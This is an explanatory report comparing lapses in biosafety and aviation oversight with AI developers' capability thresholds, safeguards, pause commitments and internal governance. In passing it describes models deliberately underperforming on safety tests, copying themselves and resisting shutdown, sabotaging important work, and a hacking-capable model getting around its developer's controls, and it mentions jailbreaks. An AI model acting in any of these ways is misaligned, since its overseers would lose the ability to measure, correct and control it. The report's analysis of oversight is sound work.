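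In its own, harsher summary, the Sunshine Project judged that fewer than 5% of the 439 committees it assessed provided an "adequate" level of public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. But the group had set that standard itself, and it was judging openness, so a secretive committee might still review experiments carefully.

Some institutions reviewed research without keeping proper records, and others had little or no working committee. Rockefeller University told Field that its committee had reviewed 161 protocols in four and a half years, mostly by email, but it could provide only one set of minutes. In *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007), Hammond told Congress that Utah State University listed at least 48 projects as approved before its committee had ever met. The University of Georgia was responsible for reviewing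 a nearby federal laboratory's experiments, which recreated major genes of the 1918 influenza virus. It had no minutes of any such review, and Hammond found no sign that its committee had met before March 2006.

Hammond repeated the survey in 2006 and tried to check what the committees had actually reviewed. He and Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute, selected 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or higher. They searched three years of minutes for federal grants that seemed to need such a laboratory. At 32 institutions they found no relevant grants. At the other 68, the minutes showed the following:

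| Relevant grants that the committee had reviewed | Institutions |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| At least half, but not all | 11 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |

These figures overstate how much research went unreviewed. Almost three-quarters of the institutions didn't routinely name the organisms in their minutes, so a committee could have discussed a grant without leaving a record that Hammond and Race could match to it. A third of the committees reviewed only recombinant work, and some of the grants may have been for research on unmodified germs, which the NIH Guidelines didn't cover. The survey measured whether outsiders could confirm that a review had taken place, and they usually couldn't.

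In *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a 2008 talk at Stanford University, Race drew on several years of survey data and called for the system's "immediate improvement or replacement". She had worked with Hammond on the data, so her conclusion doesn't independently confirm his. Other researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). Many respondents said that they didn't train their members, or that they let some research through without the full committee's input. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions admitted they had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. These answers are more convincing than a campaigner's grades because institutions had little reason to invent such failings.

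Compliance was weakest among companies, many of which had no NIH funding and so did not have to take part. Hammond found that five of the 20 largest independent US biotechnology companies had registered a committee with NIH, and only two released minutes. Both were in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where local law made the Guidelines compulsory. In November 2006 he complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused his requests. Eight then provided at least some minutes, and 17 left the NIH register without providing any.

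NIH could withdraw funding from institutions that broke the rules, but Field reports that it had done so once in about 30 years, after a professor took a gene therapy study abroad to avoid review. It usually preferred to give guidance. When Hammond complained about a genomics institute that had failed to review nine projects, some involving the plague bacterium, NIH accepted a review after the fact and thanked the institute for its response.

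NIH guidance led to some improvements. Rockefeller and Tulane universities began holding committee meetings in person after NIH clarified its expectations in 2004. Zach Adelman, who joined Virginia Tech's committee in 2007, told Undark that NIH found the committee wasn't working properly and made it re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. NIH's *rDNA Compliance Reminder* announced a programme of site visits. In 2022, however, an NIH official told Undark that the agency didn't audit committees because that wasn't its role as a funder.

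In late 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for their safety committees' minutes. None had sent any after six weeks. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. NIH's 2025 rule that institutions post their minutes online should make such checks much easier.

A committee that meets can still make the wrong decision. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the committee approved work at biosafety level 3 with DNA copies of the entire Ebola genome, although the NIH Guidelines required level 4. According to Hammond, NIH had funded the research and hadn't noticed the problem. A university spokesperson told The Scientist (*Biosafety lapses prompt govt. review*) that the researchers weren't trying to evade the rules, and that the mistake emerged when the university itself asked to move the work to a level 2 laboratory. The committee knew what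 the researchers planned and could have refused, but it seems to have misapplied the rule.

### The infection that Texas A&M didn't report

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can cause months of fever, after an experiment with an aerosol chamber. *Brucella* was a select agent, so the university had to tell the CDC immediately, but it didn't. CDC inspectors visited later that year without learning of the infection.

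Hammond uncovered it through the Texas public records law. The university first sent him one page of accident records, but after months of pressure it had released about 3,000. The CDC returned in 2007 and found that the university had let people without federal permission handle select agents, including the researcher who fell ill. It also found unreported exposures to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The CDC suspended the university's select agent research, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. Hammond was an activist, but the CDC's investigation supported his main accusations.

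The inspectors had plenty of authority and used it once they knew what had happened, but they depended on the university to report its own accidents. The people who knew about the accidents worked for the university, which would be punished if they reported them.

Other laboratories then became more forthcoming. Hammond counted at least seven reports from Texas in 2007 of incidents with select agents. Two universities that filed reports that year said they had no records of earlier incidents, even minor ones, although both had long worked with such agents. The increase probably reflected better reporting more than a sudden run of accidents.

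### Anthrax and influenza at the CDC

In June 2014, staff in a high-containment CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical that was supposed to kill them. They checked a sample for growth after 24 hours, saw none, and sent the material to laboratories with less protection. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on the test plates, which were still in the incubator. The CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of staff who might have been exposed, none of whom fell ill.

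The CDC's investigators mainly blamed the lack of a written, approved study plan. No senior scientist had reviewed the method or asked how the staff would confirm that the bacteria were dead. A reviewer with the right expertise might well have spotted the problem, but nobody had required the laboratory to consult one. Inspections weren't much help, because inspectors could examine a laboratory's rooms and records but not an experiment that its staff would devise months later. A lack of independence doesn't seem to have been the main problem either, since the Department of Agriculture was by then inspecting the CDC's own laboratories, although the CDC helps to run the Select Agent Program.

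The influenza accident had begun earlier that year, when a CDC scientist contaminated a relatively mild bird flu virus with the much deadlier H5N1, and the laboratory shipped it to researchers at the Department of Agriculture. They discovered the mistake after their chickens died, and told the CDC's influenza staff in May. The agency's leaders didn't hear about it until July. Investigators concluded that the scientist had probably been hurrying and hadn't kept the two viruses properly apart. Time pressure was partly to blame, but it was on the scientist rather than the agency's leaders, who could have stopped shipments at any point if someone had told them about the accident.

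In *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, Haines and Gronvall (2023) report that the White House ordered two expert reviews, which together recommended 33 actions in areas including incident reporting, inspections and laboratory culture.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. The FAA couldn't examine every part itself, and few people outside Boeing know its aircraft as well as its own engineers do. At Boeing, these employees acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

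The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty reading led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until it crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

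During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to up to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA officials who most needed to know about the change didn't learn of it. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements.

Independence was a problem too. In 2020 investigators for the House of Representatives' transportation committee published the results of a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure in their work for the FAA. The survey can't establish whether that pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS, but it gave Boeing evidence of the conflict of interest from its own staff two years before the first crash.

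After that crash the FAA knew much more. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. This was a bad judgment by the regulator itself. Better information from Boeing might have prevented it, but more authority would not have, because the FAA already had the power to ground the aircraft and more than four months to do so. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and restricts interference by their managers.

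### Accidents that didn't happen

Investigators look into failures like these, but rarely into experiments that a committee made safer. Swedish animal committees, however, left unusually good records. A team led by Jann Hau, whose work Varga reviews, studied minutes from 1989 to 2000 and found that the committees approved 18.1% of applications only after changes. Most of the changes were refinements, which make an experiment less painful or distressing. Some of the projects were up for renewal, so a committee had already approved an earlier version. The minutes are direct evidence that review changed research plans, but not that animals suffered less, because nobody measured what happened in the laboratory afterwards.

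Biosafety committees can also ask useful questions. Undark's reporter sat in on three meetings in New York and heard brisk discussion at all of them. At Columbia University, a community member questioned whether a laboratory wanting to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses could keep them from mixing. Adelman, who went on to chair Virginia Tech's committee, told Undark that such committees can be effective with a committed chair and strong support from the university. While he was seeking tenure, which required approval from senior colleagues, he sometimes had to tell such colleagues that their work wasn't good enough.

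Even if the Columbia laboratory improved its procedures because of that question, and the viruses then never mixed, nobody could tell whether the committee had prevented an accident or only added paperwork. Serious accidents are also so rare that a clean record is weak evidence that review works. If a laboratory would have one serious accident every 50 years on average without review, and one every 100 years with it, review would halve the risk but raise the chance of an accident-free decade only from about 82% to about 90%. Detecting that difference would take many laboratories or a very long time.

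Pooling data from many laboratories would help if they all reported their accidents. The National Academies' *The Evolving Regulatory Environment for Life Sciences* calls the American approach to biosafety "highly successful" and notes that laboratory-acquired infections are infrequent. But *The Biosafety Research Road Map* points out that few countries require laboratories to report such infections, so nobody has an accurate count. In the United States, the legal duty to report covers infections with select agents, yet Texas A&M hid one for a year. Even a reliable count wouldn't separate the effect of the committees from that of better equipment, training or vaccines.

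Aviation has much better accident data, but causes are just as hard to establish. US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash, mostly flying aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped to certify. Delegating certification work is clearly compatible with a very good safety record. But we can't tell from this record whether flying would have been safer if the FAA had done more of the work itself, and it excludes the 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

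People who run biosafety oversight disagree about the value of extra review. Boston requires an independent city committee to approve all research at biosafety levels 3 and 4. A Boston University official told Undark that the local rules didn't necessarily make anyone safer, and a city official replied that the added inspections gave an assurance that federal oversight couldn't, but neither gave figures.

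Detection is easier to measure than prevention. Researchers could use an invented protocol, as Dresser did, plant a known hazard in it, and count how many committees find the hazard. They could also check a sample of laboratories for experiments that should have gone to the committee and didn't. The second test may matter more, because no committee got to review the CDC's flawed method for killing anthrax.

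## How do AI developers decide which safeguards a model needs?

A biosafety committee can usually look up how dangerous an organism is before anyone works with it, but there is no such reference for a new AI model. The developer has to work out what harm the model could help cause, test whether it has the necessary abilities, and compare the results with a threshold written in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and many other companies used it as a template.

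### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers start with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to cause severe harm, and how. One biological threat model concerns people with some scientific training who want to start an epidemic but lack the skills to make a pathogen. A sufficiently capable AI model could make up for the missing skills.

Because companies can't prepare for every conceivable threat, OpenAI closely tracks only dangers that meet five criteria. There has to be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the abilities involved. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair. Requiring measurability is practical, but it may exclude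 serious dangers that nobody can measure yet. OpenAI keeps a second list for dangers that don't yet qualify, such as models that can copy themselves and resist shutdown.

The developer then turns the threat model into a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A separate threshold for novel weapons covers models that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the few hundred specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Novices who could become attackers far outnumber these experts, but the experts might build something worse.

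Most thresholds describe abilities, but one of Anthropic's also depends on how people use a model. It applies to systems that could plausibly sabotage important work because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross it by changing a model's permissions, without further training.

Developers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they test for the biological threshold indirectly. The easiest tests to run are sets of questions that a computer can mark. In an uplift trial, one group of people plans a task with the model's help while another has only the internet, and the developer compares their scores. A low score can mislead if the testers didn't elicit the model's best performance. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking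 the best of several attempts. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Under its framework, OpenAI should assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability if it can't overcome sandbagging.

Models keep improving between tests, so the developer also needs a safety margin. Anthropic's original policy measured this in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. The current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin would last almost ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the same margin would last less than five months.

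Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024. It admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish such a margin, and judged that the science of testing couldn't support a precise number. Instead, it began asking for a convincing case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This is more honest than using a number nobody can measure, but it relies more on the judgment of the people making the case.

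Finally, the developer chooses safeguards that fit the threat. If novices might misuse a public chatbot, it needs classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It also needs people looking for jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get around these restrictions. Legitimate researchers may need exemptions, so the developer has to check who they are. The developer also has to protect the model's parameters from theft.

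### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic called its original tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and modelled them loosely on biosafety levels. It described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it had a better idea of what more capable models would be like. In 2024 it stopped applying the levels to models and used them only for groups of safeguards, so that it could match each safeguard to a particular ability.

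In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had activated that level. It applied them as a precaution because its tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help a novice to make a weapon, although it had not shown that the model could do so.

In this case the policy worked roughly as intended. Anthropic (2026) credits the ASL-3 requirements with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and reports that it could implement the level at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but the classifiers exist and were ready when Anthropic needed them, so it didn't have to choose between breaking its policy and stopping work.

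### Do the biology tests measure the risk?

The decision also started an argument about the evidence behind it. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, looked at what eight developers had published in 2025. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models were approaching perfect scores on most of the public sets, often scoring well above human experts.

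The public tests varied a lot in quality. One was mostly like a science quiz. In part of another, the model had to find mistakes inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could read the correct protocol. Epoch AI thought more highly of the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about fixing experiments that have gone wrong and draw on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on its questions in their own specialities.

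Many of the other tests were hard to judge because companies published so little about them. In one of Anthropic's uplift trials, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the company's threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times that baseline, or 125%. Nobody could reach that threshold if the scale stopped at 100%, and Anthropic didn't publish enough for a reader to tell whether the scale went higher. Companies have a good reason to hide details that could help an attacker, but the range of a marking scale would probably not help one.

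A more basic objection from sceptics is that making a pathogen requires manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory. A model that answers questions perfectly still can't do the laboratory work or acquire specialised equipment without attracting attention. Epoch AI agreed that the tests of the time mostly missed these obstacles, but it doubted that manual skill was as decisive as some sceptics believed and pointed out that many people already have access to laboratories.

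Epoch AI concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible because the tests are more informative when a model fails. A model that can't answer textbook questions is unlikely to be much use to an attacker, but one that can answer them might be very useful or might leave the attacker stuck at the first practical problem.

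Trials in real laboratories should help, but they have weaknesses too. A trial could exaggerate the danger if the stand-in task is too easy or if participants get equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. A short trial could understate the danger, since a determined attacker might persist for years. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial but in February 2026 described the results as ambiguous. It added that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

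Anthropic calls the result a "zone of ambiguity", in which it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low or that it is high. Assuming the risk is high when it's uncertain is sensible if the extra safeguards are classifiers that most customers never notice, but it becomes much harder if the next threshold requires a company to stop training.

### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

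Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the earlier promise had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic put this in a footnote, and many readers understood the promise as binding.

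Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that the danger depends on every developer. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, it argued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to study the most capable models. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse. But it now lists security that can stop most theft attempts by governments, which the old policy had reserved for a higher level, as a recommendation for the industry.

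Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. These could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic clearly leads its competitors, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses the lead first.
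- If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to delay if its competitors are close behind and careless. A pause would hurt the company most in that situation, which is also the one it worried about when it rewrote the policy. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It clarified in an April revision that it remained free to pause.

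Anthropic has revised the policy four times since the rewrite. When Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December, the latest version was 3.4, which took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic has also delayed work without a rule requiring it to. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026), the company pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks and postponed some product launches. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei explaining that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. Amodei left open a longer delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

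Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic unlikely to pause even under the old promise, so the delay counts in the company's favour. But Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and can end it at any time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the industry should slow down, but rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Risk reports and roadmaps

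Anthropic now relies more on publishing its reasoning, in place of the promise to pause. Every three to six months, it must issue a risk report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the report, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks a model is dangerous in absolute terms, it must say so even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It must also describe any noteworthy departures from the safeguards in its previous report.

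Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims that critics can challenge separately. This gives outsiders more to examine than a statement that a model passed its tests. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its board, has also been able to request a review.

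Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic doesn't treat them as hard commitments, but it grades its progress and tries not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. In February 2026, for example, it set out to find more serious jailbreaks in its own biological and chemical classifiers than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal in October with an automated system, almost three months early. Anthropic set the target and judged the result, but readers can at least compare the result with a goal and date published beforehand.

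A roadmap is better suited to work that takes years, such as protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service. It gives much weaker protection if a dangerous model arrives early, because Anthropic could miss a goal, report the failure openly and continue training without violating the policy.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI uses two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, for example by helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI must secure such a model during development and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that is good at hacking might get around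 the company's own controls.

A model at the Critical level could open a new route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, it would be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI hadn't specified any when it published the framework in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, criticizes this gap and says the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

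The gap mattered sixteen months later, when OpenAI concluded after several days of tests and expert assessment that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in a model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company announced this the next day, 7 August. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use in which Astra acted as an agent, including during training. It paused activities that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements, but not all of Astra's development.

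On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at Critical. Acting while it was still unsure had let OpenAI strengthen its controls more than three weeks earlier.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. If the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, it could continue any work that met them. But OpenAI itself decided what the standard was, when it already had the model and faced competition. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the whole framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. The September announcement still used the existing Critical threshold.

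The two companies also set different thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or if the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If each generation took four weeks, OpenAI could train three more before the second condition applied. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall rate of progress, which should appear sooner, but Anthropic then has to decide whether AI probably caused the acceleration.

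### How other developers differ

Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. They cover misuse, AI research and misalignment, and include harmful manipulation. The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026 it added another set, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain areas.

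Meta's framework, as METR described it in December 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but not automated AI research. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an ability people can already get elsewhere may not count. xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmark scores. Clear numbers are harder to reinterpret under pressure, but they are only as reliable as the benchmarks, and the biological benchmarks had serious weaknesses.

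None of the twelve companies METR counted was Chinese, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such a policy. In 2025, Epoch AI found no published information on whether the leading Chinese company DeepSeek had tested its models for biological risks. DeepSeek could have tested them privately. But it releases its models' parameters for anyone to download, so it couldn't withdraw a model if later tests revealed a problem.

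The table compares selected thresholds. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow METR's account from December 2025.

| Developer and threshold | Trigger | Required safeguards | Must development stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | ASL-3 protections or better, including classifiers and security controls | No |
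| Anthropic: automated research | AI could replace all its research staff, or has probably helped to double the pace of progress | Roadmap goals, monitoring of internal development, externally reviewed risk reports | Only as needed if it has a clear lead or its competitors are safer |
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for novices creating known threats | Security during development; misuse safeguards before release | No, but release must wait |
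| OpenAI: Critical, all three areas | A new route to severe harm | Safeguards during development | Yes, until OpenAI has specified an adequate standard |
| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Deployment safeguards and protection of the parameters | The framework has conditions for halting |
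| Meta: critical risk | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Measures that reduce the risk | Yes, if Meta can't reduce it |
| xAI: malicious use and loss of control | Numerical benchmarks | Deployment safeguards and protection of the parameters | No condition for halting development, though there is one for deployment |

### Correcting the rules or weakening them?

Companies wrote many of these thresholds before any of their models were close to reaching them, so some were bound to be wrong. Critics worry that companies discover the mistakes only when a threshold becomes expensive to comply with. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions".

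Some revisions have plausible explanations. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself as a reason for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had originally described wasn't dangerous enough to require them, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. In May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, it stopped requiring that level's security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of users finding a jailbreak, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to it. That argument follows from the threat model, at least for weapons that novices might make.

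The history of the AI research threshold is more troubling. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this point, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. In July the company clarified that even the higher threshold wouldn't apply if AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept the overall rate of progress steady.

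Anthropic had some good reasons. It found the old threshold difficult to assess objectively, and it published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage instead of relying on its own doubtful judgment that the model fell short of the threshold. The July change fits a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But for a model between the old and new thresholds, Anthropic previously had to show that the risk was acceptable and now has to report only what the risk is. The critics are right that this is a weaker promise. They have less of a case on known biological weapons, where Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

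Williams and Freund also disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause. They warmed to it after considering Anthropic's alternatives. Anthropic might have fallen behind if it had kept the promise and honoured it, and using the exception instead would have given it a reason to understate how much its models added to the danger. High thresholds created a similar temptation, because admitting that a model had crossed one could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. They thought it was better to admit openly that the promise was unrealistic, but worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the risk reports.

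Their argument explains why Anthropic might abandon a promise to stop even if its competitors didn't, but the policy depends on competitors much less than this implies. Williams and Freund propose that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals and require the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level. Anthropic could do both without better biology tests or a competitor's cooperation.

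## Who inside an AI company can stop a model?

A threshold matters only if someone has the authority to act when a valuable model crosses it. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives and senior staff make the routine decisions about training and release. The companies differ mainly in who can overrule those decisions and how much those people know at the time.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

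OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work to advise the company's leadership. The leadership appoints the group's members and can reject their advice. The April 2025 framework didn't name the members, and a spokesperson told Obsolete only that Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for two months. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many members are also responsible for launching products.

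The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can overrule the executives and delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff such as the heads of security and preparedness. The committee became independent of management in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

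The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change in court, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions that they secured for permitting it. The group thinks the most important is that, when making safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director therefore can't justify a risky release by shareholders' returns, but could still argue that OpenAI needs the money for its mission.

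Under the agreements, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and read its papers. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

On paper, no one outside management at Anthropic or Google DeepMind has power over releases as direct as the committee's. But the agreements specifically mention halting a release, so it is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run or the internal use of a model. The committee also relies heavily on executives for information. And when the agreements took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The agreements gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors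 who were not on the company's board, including the committee's chair.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Christiano once led OpenAI's alignment research and later worked on AI testing for the US government, so he should be able to question a technical argument without relying on the staff who wrote it.

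### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic leaves most decisions to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to carry out the company's safety policy. As Anthropic describes the process, specialists draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy and interprets the policy when its wording is unclear.

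Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the job in October 2024. A founder can probably refuse a chief executive more easily than a middle manager can. But Kaplan owned part of the company and had helped build the models he was judging. The policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a risk report after the two executives have approved it. But both must also approve the report if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk and wants to continue largely because competitors' models are about as dangerous. An extra check makes sense here, because any company in a race can make the same argument. However, the executives are the first to judge how much their decision depends on it.

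*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post from 2023, describes the Trust as a body of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five, but he left long before he joined OpenAI's committee. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers and the right to regular briefings.

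The Trust's main power is still indirect. It elects most of the directors, who could replace the chief executive, but that is a slow and drastic way to stop a release. One commenter on the 2023 post argued that the board of a public benefit corporation could already dismiss a chief executive, even at great cost to shareholders, and win in court if it had followed a reasonable process. If so, the Trust adds little to directors' legal powers, and its value depends on choosing directors who would use them. Anthropic also designed the Trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent.

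Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 of them must receive the unredacted risk report, so executives can't easily mislead the board about its contents without many colleagues noticing.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review and approve the plan. The framework gives three examples of these bodies but doesn't specify which of them must approve. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on risks from very capable systems. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which two senior managers chaired in 2025, reviews projects more generally. The third is a compliance council at Google, the parent company.

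These councils have more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group because they approve plans, but their leaders are company executives. Google has no body resembling the Foundation or the Trust. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

| Body | Who sits on it | Who appoints it | What it sees | Power over a model |
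|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | OpenAI's leadership | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Advises |
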